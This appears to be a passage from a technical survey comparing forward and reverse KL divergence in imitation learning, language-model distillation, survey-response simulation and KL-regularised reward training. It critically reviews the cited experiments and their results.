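FAIRL beat AIRL in all twelve combinations of robot and number of demonstrations when the imitator sampled its actions, and in nine of twelve when it always took its most likely action. Sampling lowered AIRL's scores much more than FAIRL's. On Hopper with 32 demonstrations, AIRL's score fell from 3,425 to 2,524 and FAIRL's only from 3,428 to 3,415. One would expect the opposite if reverse KL produced the narrower policy. The entropy bonus may be responsible, because the researchers tuned its weight separately for each method. They also report that with enough tuning either method can beat the other, and they draw no conclusion about whether fitting one peak is better than covering all of them.

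This experiment also could not have settled that question, because the imitator had exactly the same architecture as the expert, a bell curve squashed to fit the range of allowed actions. The imitator could therefore have represented the expert exactly, so any difference in scores comes from limited data or imperfect training. The expert was also a machine whose action distribution had a single peak in each situation. Ghasemipour and colleagues say a proper test would need experts who do the task in several ways.

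The poor scores for behaviour cloning may also be partly due to the thinning of the demonstrations, which removed 95% of the decisions. This hurts behaviour cloning most, because the adversarial methods can make up for missing data by training in the simulator. Foster and colleagues later showed that behaviour cloning need not fail on long tasks when the policy class contains the expert, but their guarantee assumes complete runs.

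In separate experiments, Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with hand-drawn target distributions over positions, which any policy may be unable to produce. They used a reverse KL method to train a point to trace a figure of eight and a spiral, and it covered these spread-out shapes well. So reverse KL does not always settle on one part of a target when the policy can move between parts during a run. They warn, however, that a policy may never discover disconnected parts. The choice between left and right at an obstacle is closer to this disconnected case.

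### Letting the data choose the divergence

In *f-GAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid choosing a divergence by hand. Their method, also called f-GAIL, adds a third network to the policy and the discriminator. This network represents the function $f$ that defines an f-divergence. It is trained to make the measured difference between expert and imitator as large as possible, while the policy is trained to reduce that difference. The idea is that a larger measured difference gives the policy more to improve on.

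The constraints on $f$ do not fix its scale. If $f$ defines a valid divergence, so does $10f$, which always gives a value ten times larger. No divergence is therefore the largest, and the result depends on the network and on how long it trains between policy updates. On Reacher, where an arm must reach a target, the score was −22.8 with a one-layer network, −10.6 with four layers and −15.8 with seven. The expert scored −4.5.

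Zhang and colleagues ran tests on six simulated tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 decisions each from policies they had trained by reinforcement learning. These are some of the average scores. RKL-VIM is another adversarial method that minimizes reverse KL.

| Task and demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 3,129 | 1,413 | 2,328 | 1,200 | 2,996 | 3,593 |
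| Walker, 4 | 848 | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 | 5,657 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 4,027 | 4,340 | 4,501 | 2,952 | 4,445 | 4,501 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 5,391 | 7,268 | 7,034 | 5,772 | 9,180 | 10,400 |

f-GAIL usually outperforms every baseline, but their claim that it does so in all tasks is too strong. In 4 of the 23 combinations of task and number of demonstrations, including two in this table, some baseline scored higher by a small margin.

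AIRL and RKL-VIM both minimize reverse KL but estimate it differently. On Walker with 4 demonstrations, RKL-VIM scored more than twice as much as AIRL, while on HalfCheetah with 25 it scored a third less. GAIL, which minimizes a different divergence, often scored between them. Since two reverse KL methods can differ this much, a difference between one forward KL method and one reverse KL method is weak evidence about the effect of the KL's direction. Zhang and colleagues also included no adversarial method that minimizes forward KL, and they did not deliberately put the experts outside the policy class. Their scores measure success at the task, and a policy can score well while behaving quite differently from its demonstrator.

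### Reverse KL without an adversary

Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that imitators often use a Gaussian distribution for their actions and so cannot match the expert exactly. They prefer reverse KL in such cases because they consider it safer. Their argument is the same as in the obstacle example, and it has the same weakness when the behaviours that reverse KL leaves out are protective.

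In an adversarial method, the discriminator's reward is valid only for the policy it was trained on, so the policy has to change in small steps. Arenz and Neumann's main contribution is a training objective that adds to this reward a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They prove that any improvement in the combined objective, however large, also lowers the reverse KL if the discriminator is perfect. They also show that AIRL already works this way, although its inventors presented it as an adversarial method.

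Arenz and Neumann also derived O-NAIL, a version that learns only from recorded demonstrations, without running the imitator during training. On the same four simulated robots, with up to 50 demonstrations of a thousand steps each, it scored higher than both behaviour cloning and ValueDice, an adversarial method that also minimizes reverse KL from recorded data. O-NAIL took up to 10,000 policy steps between discriminator updates, while ValueDice took one. Arenz and Neumann tested both methods without the regularization that often helps adversarial training, and they do not claim a practical advantage for O-NAIL.

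Every policy started from behaviour cloning, and O-NAIL learned nothing when it started from random behaviour with the same settings. If expert and imitator hardly overlap, the discriminator can separate them perfectly, and its output no longer indicates how the imitator should change. Reverse KL therefore relied on behaviour cloning, which minimises forward KL, to get close enough to the expert first. The experiment does not test the safety argument, because the demonstrator was again an SAC policy and the imitator used the same type of distribution, a squashed Gaussian.

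Later work has often started from the preference for reverse KL. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for using it: Ke and colleagues argue for fitting one peak, reverse KL uses situations that the imitator itself reaches, and the paper's baselines also use it. Only the first reason concerns which error should remain when the imitator cannot match the human exactly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' case for learning by interaction supports the second.

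### Forecasting human drivers

Recorded driving comes closer to the question. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, trained models to forecast where a car would go next, given its past path and a map built from cameras and laser scans. They wanted forecasts that cover most of what drivers do and rarely run into obstacles. Their loss for a whole path $x$ has one term for each aim:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ln q(x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\ln\tilde p(x)\big].$$

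The first term is the log loss of behaviour cloning. The second term penalizes forecasts that are unlikely for a human driver, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Unlike reverse KL, the second term omits the entropy of $q$. On its own it would put all the probability on the most likely path, so only the first term preserves any variety.

Nobody knows the human probability of an arbitrary path, and the records contain only one path for each scene. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ in the second term with a simple approximation $\tilde p$, which they trained separately on the same data. This approximation assigns each map location a score, which is generally high for roads and low for visible obstacles. They kept it simple because a flexible estimate might wrongly rule out a safe road because no recorded driver had used it.

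For the tests, they recorded about three hours of mostly suburban driving in northern California, which gave over 10,000 training examples and 1,200 test examples. They also used KITTI, a smaller public driving dataset. They compared three policy classes. "Linear" uses only the car's past path, "Field" uses the map, and "RNN", a recurrent neural network, uses both. The next table shows how the two scores changed when they added the second term, with $\beta=0.1$ except for the RNN on KITTI, where it was 0.3. Positive numbers are improvements, in nats per path.

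| Data and model | Coverage of recorded paths | Forecasts' score under $\tilde p$ |
|---|---|---|
| California, Linear | −2.5 | +10.4 |
| California, Field | −0.7 | +9.7 |
| California, RNN | −3.3 | +6.0 |
| KITTI, Linear | +1.4 | +12.3 |
| KITTI, Field | −1.9 | +12.3 |
| KITTI, RNN | −1.9 | +0.8 |

The RNN was the best of the three models on both measures before the second term was added, and it gained the least from the addition. On the California data it lost 3.3 nats, so it gives a typical recorded path about a twenty-seventh of its former probability density. The gain of 0.8 on KITTI is within the statistical error. The weaker models gained more, usually with a smaller loss of coverage. This fits the idea that a penalty on unlikely behaviour is most useful when the policy class is poor.

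However, the gains come partly from using the same approximation, $\tilde p$, in both training and testing. On KITTI, the Linear model's score under $\tilde p$ improved by 12.3 nats, even though the average squared distance between its forecasts and the recorded path rose from 16.2 to 28.3. The approximation also scores each moment separately, so it can give a good score to a path that no one would drive if each position on it is plausible.

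Rhinehart and colleagues show examples in which forecasts made without the second term run into obvious obstacles, while many made with it avoid them, but they do not report a collision rate. The models also only forecast and never control a car, so they don't face situations caused by their own driving, and no other driver reacts to them. Testing whether the same trade-off leads to fewer accidents would require a simulation with other road users.

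This is still a test with human demonstrators, and the drivers are certainly outside the Linear model's class because they could see the road, which is not part of the model's input. No one can tell whether they are also outside the RNN's class, because the human probabilities are unknown.

One baseline, GAIL with a Wasserstein discriminator, is a form of moment matching. It minimizes the largest difference in averages between human and imitated driving, over functions that do not change too steeply. On the California data it had much lower coverage than any of the three models, and the worst score under $\tilde p$ of any method, −221.5 against −125.0 for the RNN without the second term. The score improved to −152.1 when Rhinehart and colleagues trained the same kind of objective by differentiating through the simulated motion of the car. Much of the gap therefore came from a failure of training,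 so the result does not show that matching moments is the wrong aim.

Common ways of scoring forecasts can hide the same errors as the training losses. One measure scores only the best of 12 sampled paths, so a model can do well even if most of its paths collide with something. Another averages the distance over all samples, which rewards a path down the middle when drivers go left or right. A developer who picks a model by either measure is therefore also choosing which kind of error to accept, whatever the training loss was.

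### Richer policy classes

A more direct remedy is to give the imitator a policy class that can represent several peaks. Rhinehart and colleagues tested this on a single intersection where the demonstrated paths went left, right or straight on. The baseline could not represent this choice because it used only one bell curve for each time step. Both the baseline and the RNN minimized forward KL, but the average squared distance from the demonstrated path to the closest sampled path was 56.9 for the baseline and 0.0006 for the RNN.

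The RNN also draws each step from a bell curve, but the curve's centre depends on the steps already taken. A small random movement to the left at the start can therefore lead to a full left turn, so the distribution over whole paths has three peaks. The Linear model also works step by step, but its distance was still 28.5, so a suitable output format does not help much if the rest of the model cannot use it.

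Combining several policies is another way to get several peaks. Chang and colleagues' AILBoost keeps a weighted collection of policies, picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. This is the coin toss that removed all error from the three-action problem. It also solves Minka's two forks, because the imitator keeps to one style for the whole run.

With such a collection, reverse KL no longer favours staying on one side of the obstacle. If people go left and right equally often and the first policy copies only the left turns, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats, as before. Adding a policy that copies the right turns lowers it to 0.37 at a weight of 10%, and to zero at equal weights. AILBoost trains each new policy to reduce the remaining divergence, so a behaviour the earlier policies missed earns a high reward if the new policy happens to find it.

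On simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, AILBoost outperformed earlier methods, including ValueDICE, and stayed competitive even with a single demonstration. But one demonstration can't show that an expert has several styles, so a good score there doesn't show whether the collection of policies recovers them. The main adversarial baselines also minimized reverse KL, so the comparison is mostly about how the methods reuse old data.

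Many robots that learn from human demonstrations now use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action in many small steps and can represent action distributions with almost any number of peaks. *IMLE Policy* (2025) compares a diffusion policy with two alternatives on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped object. In the centre, the demonstrations are evenly split between pushing left and pushing right. Near the edges, most push towards the closer side and a few go the other way.

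Near an edge, the diffusion policy tended to favour one of the two directions and drop the other. Flow matching, a related method that learns a smooth path from noise to action, averaged the directions, which put excess probability between them. Both methods can represent two peaks. The third method, IMLE Policy, reproduced both directions, including the rare one. In its basic form, implicit maximum likelihood estimation generates several candidate actions and, for each demonstration, pulls the nearest candidate towards it, so that every demonstration has a candidate close by. Like the best-of-12 measure for driving forecasts, this basic objective does not directly penalize a candidate that is far from all the demonstrations.

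The evidence is limited to plotted trajectories from one task, in a paper that introduces the method that performed best. Still, it shows that training can fail to find a human policy even when a richer policy class can represent it, and that training may miss the behaviour of a small minority. A richer output format also cannot supply information that the imitator lacks, such as the traffic officer's signals.

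## Experiments with language models

In distillation, one language model (the student) learns to copy another (the teacher). At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. It is also useful for comparing losses, because researchers can compute both KLs exactly and the student, which is usually much smaller than the teacher, probably can't match it everywhere.

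### The case for reverse KL

Distillation of neural networks began with forward KL. In 2023, Gu, Dong and colleagues introduced MiniLLM, which used reverse KL instead. The worry about forward KL was that a small student trained to cover everything the teacher might write would also write things the teacher almost never would. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024), such a student can produce hallucinations and low-quality text. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), by Wu, Tao and colleagues, recounts the argument, which was illustrated with a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture with several peaks, much like the bell curve at the obstacle. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Agarwal and colleagues, contains a similar picture.

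The survey recommends forward KL for translation, where few answers are acceptable, and reverse KL for dialogue, where many are. This is sensible advice for producing one good reply, but not for copying how people behave, because reverse KL drops some behaviours and people differ more in dialogue than in translation.

### Whether the Gaussian picture applies to tokens

Wu and colleagues object that a language model is nothing like a Gaussian. Its output is a list of separate probabilities, and the list can have as many peaks as the teacher's. They prove their point one token at a time. Let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $j$, and let $z_j$ be the student's *logit*, the raw score that a function called softmax turns into $q_j$. The gradients of the two losses are

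$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j}=q_j-p_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_j}=q_j\Big(\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big).$$

Forward and reverse KL are each zero for every token only when the student equals the teacher. In small simulations, students trained for 200 epochs (passes over the data) matched the teacher under either loss, whatever the shape of the teacher's distribution.

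The proof assumes that every logit can move freely, so the student can match the teacher exactly and the two KLs have the same optimum. A real student computes its logits for millions of contexts from one set of weights, so changing a logit in one context changes logits in others. *SelecTKD* (2025) repeats the result, says it holds under appropriate conditions, and adds that reverse KL is strictly convex in the student's probabilities. Strict convexity rules out a second minimum when the student can produce any distribution, but not when its weights limit which distributions it can produce.

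Wu and colleagues are right that the output format doesn't force a student to choose one peak. They also found that forward KL first fits the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL first fits the unlikely ones. This order matters when training stops early, as it usually does. It follows from the gradients. The table shows how strongly each divergence pushes on a logit for two errors, assuming that the student is otherwise close to the teacher.

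| Error | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student gives 0.1% to a token that the teacher gives one in a million | 0.0010 down | 0.0069 down |
| Student gives 0.001% to a token that the teacher gives 1% | 0.0100 up | 0.00007 up |

Reverse KL pushes the excess probability down about a hundred times as hard as it pushes the dropped token's probability back up. Forward KL pushes the dropped token's probability up ten times as hard as it pushes the excess down. So a student whose training stops early can keep different errors under the two losses, even if it would eventually have matched the teacher under both.

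Wu and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on real language models and considered the difference minor. They scored the student models by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Reverse KL scored higher in five of six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and forward KL scored higher in the other, by 0.8 points.

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that the shared optimum requires a student with enough capacity and exact optimization, and that neither condition holds in practice. They found larger differences in quality. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, the average ROUGE-L was 26.7 for reverse KL and 22.9 for forward KL. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, it was 27.3 for reverse KL and 25.7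 for forward KL. With a pair of older OPT models, the two were almost equal.

Their illustrations are less convincing than these results. In one, reverse KL converges much faster than forward KL with a 50,000-token vocabulary, but the student's logits are unconstrained, so this example shows only a difference in speed. The illustration that does restrict the student fits one Gaussian to a mixture of two, the same example that Wu and colleagues rejected.

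Luong and colleagues also found that the student trained with reverse KL produced less diverse text by one measure. The share of two-word phrases that were distinct was 0.600 after reverse KL and 0.755 after forward KL. Another measure of diversity, based on how much the outputs overlap with each other, hardly differed. The reverse KL student's average confidence in its predictions was 0.91, higher than the teacher's, while the forward KL student's was 0.75.

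They trace the overconfidence to a property of the loss. For any one target token $m$, reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{q_m\ln\frac{q_m}{p_m}+(1-q_m)\ln\frac{1-q_m}{1-p_m}}_{\text{target against the rest}}+(1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p),$$

where $\hat q$ and $\hat p$ describe how the other tokens share what is left. A student that cannot get those shares right can still reduce the last term by raising $q_m$. Suppose the teacher gives the target 60% and two alternatives 20% each, but the student can only divide the remainder between them in the ratio nine to one. Reverse KL is then lowest when the target has 68%. Under forward KL the last term has the teacher's fixed weight, $1-p_m$, so the target stays at 60%. In this example reverse KL responds to an error among the less common actions by making all of them together rarer.

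Luong and colleagues removed this effect by replacing the factor $1-q_m$ with a constant. ROUGE-L improved, but the share of distinct phrases rose only from 0.601 to 0.622, so most of the lost diversity must have another cause.

### A student with too few weights

Zucchet and Linderman use a model that avoids the objection to Gaussians but still cannot match its teacher. It has a softmax output over a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each context is a fixed random list of 128 numbers, and a single weight matrix turns every list into next-token probabilities. The teacher's distribution for each context is also random, so there is no pattern to learn, and adding contexts makes the task harder.

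The experiments measure *entropy*, $H(q)=-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j$, which is zero if the model always picks the same token and $\ln k$ if it chooses equally among $k$ tokens. With few contexts, the student nearly matches the teacher and the two losses give almost the same entropy, as Wu and colleagues would expect. With more contexts, forward KL always leaves the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL leaves the student with less, unless there are too many contexts or the teacher's choices are too varied, in which case the student again has more.

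The change follows from writing reverse KL as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\sum_j q_j\ln p_j-H(q).$$

Reverse KL is the student's cross-entropy against the teacher minus the student's entropy. The first term is lowest when the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely tokens, and the second favours spreading out. If the teacher is nearly uniform, the first term is almost the same for every token, so the second dominates. Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward and reverse KL reduce to the same least-squares problem in the limit of a nearly uniform teacher. With 2,048 contexts, a teacher whose entropy is 0.10 nats below the maximum then produces a student whose entropy is only about 0.006 nats below it with either loss.

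The traffic officer example shows the same thing with two contexts. The officer waves six drivers in ten through, and drivers obey 99% of the time. An imitator that cannot see the officer must use the same probability of going for both signals. With forward KL, that probability is the ordinary average of the drivers' probabilities, or 60%. With reverse KL, it is the geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of going and stopping sum to one, or 71%. The drivers' entropy is 0.06 nats, compared with 0.67 for the forward KL imitator and 0.60 for the reverse KL imitator. Reverse KL therefore fails to produce a confident imitator here, and its imitator is more likely than forward KL's to go when the officer signals stop.

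Zucchet and Linderman did not see reverse KL raise average entropy in any of their large language models, but they expect it to raise entropy in some contexts even when the average falls. So a developer who chose reverse KL to keep a student from doing things the teacher is unlikely to do may get the least protection where the teacher is hardest to copy.

### Why forward KL raises entropy

For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact identity. At the end of training, averaged over contexts,

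$$H(\text{student})=H(\text{teacher})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}).$$

The proof multiplies all the student's logits by $1+\varepsilon$, which makes it slightly more confident everywhere. A language model can always do this by rescaling its last layer. The forward KL then changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_q[z]-\mathbb{E}_p[z],$$

the student's average logit minus the average logit of the tokens the teacher picks. At an optimum no small change can reduce the loss, so this difference must average zero over contexts. Since $\ln q_j$ equals $z_j$ minus a constant that is the same for every token, $-\ln q_j$ also has the same average whether the student or the teacher chooses the token. Its average under the student is the student's entropy. Its average under the teacher is the log loss, which is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

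As in the earlier result about exponential families, minimizing forward KL matches an average, here the average of the student's own logit. The same is true for the bell curve with adjustable width. Its entropy is 2.14 nats and the entropy of the human steering angles is 1.42 nats. The difference is the forward KL of 0.72 nats computed earlier.

The identity holds on average but can fail in a single context. In the traffic officer example, the forward KL imitator has 0.62 nats more entropy than drivers whether the officer waves or signals stop, but its forward KL is 0.46 when the officer waves and 0.85 when the officer signals stop. Zucchet and Linderman show that the identity would hold in every context if the model could adjust its confidence separately in each.

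Reverse KL has no such identity. The same argument shows only that, on average, the student's log probabilities vary no more than the teacher's across the student's own choices.

### Entropy in models trained on human text

Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, but one form of the identity does not require it: a model trained to predict text should have an average entropy equal to its log loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public, and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Entropy and loss agreed closely, even though developers usually stop training before full convergence. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, OLMo 2 satisfied the identity on those examples but no longer on the original text.

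Fine-tuning also lowered entropy, although it too minimizes forward KL. This is consistent with the identity, which compares the model with whoever wrote its latest training data, because fine-tuning examples are much more uniform than web text.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models "leak probability mass outside the support of the data distribution" rather than being overconfident. There is good evidence that the models are not overconfident, since an overconfident model would have less entropy than log loss. But the equality of entropy and log loss does not show that they leak, because a perfect copy of human writers, with a forward KL of zero, would satisfy it too. Measuring the leak would require subtracting the human entropy from the log loss, and samples of text can't certify a large lower bound on that entropy. The more direct evidence is the earlier experiment on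 artificial text by Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, in which small models gave probability to words that could not come next.

Even a known rise in entropy would not show that the extra actions are harmful, because entropy ignores which action has which probability. In the three-action problem, people have an entropy of 0.74 nats, and policy M, which takes the harmful action 40% of the time, has 1.09. But a policy that took $a$ 55% of the time, $b$ 1% and the harmful $c$ 44% would have exactly the human entropy. An imitator could also gain entropy harmlessly by choosing more evenly between $a$ and $b$. In a language model, the extra probability might go to a clumsy synonym or to a command that deletes files, so higher entropy is a reason to check which outputs have become more likely.

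### Which text the student learns from

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. This is usually combined with reverse KL, so if the student's outputs show little variety, either the use of its own text or the reverse KL could be the cause. To separate the two, Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using each of the four combinations of forward or reverse KL with text from the student or the teacher. They repeated this with teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

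Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and with either source of text. On-policy text raised entropy slightly compared with the teacher's text, but the choice of KL changed it two to three times as much. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. Each combination was run only once per teacher, so the ratio is rough, but the effects went in the same direction for all three teachers.

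Forward KL looked worse on accuracy when the students sampled freely. When they sampled more cautiously, all twelve scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 42.9% before distillation. Zucchet and Linderman suggest that much of forward KL's apparent disadvantage came from its higher entropy, which gives a long solution more chances to go wrong. A developer can reduce this entropy after training by adjusting how the model samples.

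So an imitator can learn from situations it reaches itself without using reverse KL, as DAgger already does.

In principle, on-policy training of this kind should include in each token's loss the effect of that token on everything the student writes afterwards. Most implementations leave this out because it is very noisy to estimate. The student then learns how to recover from its mistakes, but training does not penalize earlier tokens for leading to them.

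To save memory, many implementations compare the student and teacher only on the $k$ most likely tokens and rescale both distributions to sum to one over those tokens. The student then gets no signal about how much probability to give all the other tokens, which may include the rare harmful actions. Grouping the other tokens into one extra category controls their total probability, but not how the student divides it among them.

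Reverse KL does more damage in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the copy more certain, the student learns that certainty, and its lower entropy carries over into the next copy. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model this way on chemistry questions, and with reverse KL its entropy collapsed. They also found that Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) describe their self-distillation loss as reverse KL but use forward KL in their code. Published comparisons of the two losses may contain other mistakes of this kind.

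### Combining the two directions

Several researchers have tried to combine the advantages of forward and reverse KL. Adding the two losses is unreliable because the gradient of forward KL on a logit is always between −1 and 1, while the gradient of reverse KL can become very large where the teacher's probability is tiny. In a simulation by Luong and colleagues, the reverse KL gradient was up to eight times as large as the forward KL gradient early in training, so an equal blend would mostly follow reverse KL.

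Wu and colleagues set the weights of forward and reverse KL separately for each token position, giving forward KL more weight when the student is further off on the likely tokens. In their tests, this method beat forward KL alone, reverse KL alone and an equal blend of the two. In later tests on Qwen3 by Luong and colleagues, it scored 25.9, below reverse KL's 27.3.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, use reverse KL everywhere and add forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, meaning that its entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. This covers about 15 to 20% of tokens. A measurement on competition mathematics problems motivated the method. The 8-billion-parameter teacher had an entropy of at least 1 nat at 18.5% of tokens, while a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled with reverse KL did at only 6.8%. Such high-entropy tokens are often the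 points where a solution could go several ways.

They compared their students with ordinary on-policy distillation on six mathematics tests. The first column of gains is the rise in the percentage of correct answers, and the second is the rise in the percentage of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Student parameters | Gain per attempt | Gain with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
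| 0.6 billion | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 billion | 1.80 | 5.05 |

The larger gains with eight attempts suggest that the students kept more ways of solving a problem, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. More than half of the 5.05-point gain came from two tests, one with 30 problems and one with 40, and the new student solved three more problems on each. The score also counts only the best of the eight attempts, like the best-of-12 measure for driving forecasts, so a student could score well while producing more bad solutions.

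Jin and colleagues trained another student with reverse KL and an extra reward for entropy. It reached a similar entropy, but its forward KL from the teacher at uncertain positions was consistently higher. The reward made the student's output more varied, but not in the way the teacher's is. To recover dropped behaviours, a student needs information about which ones are missing, which forward KL provides.

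Jin and colleagues compute their forward KL term over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so that the student doesn't have to learn the rest. As they write it, the term is lowest when the student gives every other token zero probability. This would remove both rare harmful actions and rare protective ones.

*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) changes the target instead of the loss. It trains the student on a mixture of the student's and teacher's distributions, giving the teacher more weight where the student is uncertain. This is meant to avoid what the paper calls confident conflicts, where the student assigns high probability to one token but the teacher's text contains another. Many of these conflicts involve trivial details such as spaces, line breaks and equation formatting. One version samples text from a geometric mixture and fine-tunes the student on it. The table compares this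 with fine-tuning on text from the student or teacher alone, for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

| Source of training text | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 70.6 | 11.1 | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 69.4 | 8.7 | 38.8 |
| Geometric mixture | 70.9 | 11.5 | 42.0 |

Training on the mixture worked better than training on the teacher's text, but training on the student's own solutions gave most of the gain. Staying close to what the student already does seems to have helped more than the mixing did.

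This approach is risky for copying people's caution because it corrects the student least when the student is confidently wrong. In the on-policy version, the teacher's weight is the square of the student's entropy, with entropy scaled from 0 to 1, so an entropy of 0.1 gives the teacher a weight of 1%. At that weight, if the teacher stops 90% of the time in some situation and the student stops 1% of the time, an ordinary (non-geometric) mixture gives a target of less than 2%. The target moves as the student changes, so training may still correct the mistake, but only slowly.

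*KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) reports that a fixed target mixture of 75% teacher and 25% student did better than other divergences, but its printed formula gives 25% teacher and 75% student at the chosen setting of 0.25. The full method averaged 43.6% over nine tests, against 42.3% for ordinary distillation with forward KL. It also matches the student's internal activity to the teacher's, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence.

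### Fitting people's survey answers

When thousands of people answer the same multiple-choice survey question, the share giving each answer is a direct estimate of the human policy, so researchers can compute the forward or reverse KL. A model can represent any set of shares for a single question, but errors remain because one set of weights has to serve many questions and groups, and because the description of a group leaves out most of what leads its members to differ.

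*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains a model on questions paired with descriptions of a group, such as people in the southern United States, and minimizes the forward KL from the group's answers to the model's. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also uses forward KL, for groups such as the population of a country, and reads the model's answer from its first-token probabilities. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) starts with a similar training phase, but its printed formula is reverse KL.

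Reverse KL is awkward here because the observed shares come from a sample. If 2% of a group would give some answer and the survey reaches 100 of its members, there is a 13% chance that none of them gives it. The observed share is then zero, and the reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives the answer some probability, as a softmax always does. One would have to adjust the zeros before training. Forward KL stays finite, but training on it still pushes the model's probability for that answer toward zero.

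The losses also treat minority answers differently when nothing in the model's input distinguishes two groups. Suppose a community makes up a tenth of respondents, and half its members choose an answer that only 1% of everyone else chooses. Forward KL gives the answer its overall share, 5.9%, which is right for the population as a whole but not for the community. Reverse KL gives it the rescaled geometric average of the two groups' shares, 1.6%, which is close to the majority's 1% and too low for both the community and the whole population.

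A low average loss is weak evidence that a model has preserved minority answers, as it is for other rare behaviours. Testing this requires comparing how often the model and people give each answer, on questions and groups that were not in the training data, and checking rare answers separately.

Like the imitator at Minka's two forks, a model that answers each question separately can match the group's shares on every question and still give combinations of answers that nobody in the group gives. Reproducing the combinations that respondents do give requires training data that keeps each person's answers together and a model that conditions each answer on its earlier ones.

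## When a reward is optimized on top of an imitator

A pure imitator is often only the first stage of a finished system. Developers train a language model to predict human text, which minimizes forward KL, and then use reinforcement learning to make it score well on a reward, such as human approval or correct answers. Because rewards have errors, a common design also penalizes the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. Write $p$ for the human policy, $q$ for the imitator and $\pi$ for the reward-trained policy. Training then maximizes

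$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The imitator serves as the *reference*. The penalty is a reverse KL, but with the imitator in the human's place. If $\pi$ can be any distribution, the best one is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an action's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes this kind of training as minimizing reverse KL to a reward-tilted version of the reference. It adds that this description does not fit some recent methods, which leave out the KL penalty.

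### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to the human

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows in a two-line proof that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the human. Suppose people never take some action, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time but otherwise matches them, and the reward-trained policy is identical to the imitator. The forward KL from human to imitator is $-\ln 0.995$, about 0.005 nats, and the KL from policy to imitator is zero. But the KL from policy to human is infinite, and it stays infinite if we replace the 0.5% with any smaller nonzero probability. This is possible because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

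In that example the policy adds nothing to the imitator's error. A reward can make the error much larger, as we can see by splitting the reverse KL from the human into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right].$$

The penalty limits only the first part. The second part is the log of the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human probability, averaged over the policy's actions. Suppose the imitator takes some action a hundred times as often as people do, but still so rarely that the imitator's forward KL is tiny. If the reward favours that action, the policy takes it more and more often, and the second part rises towards $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

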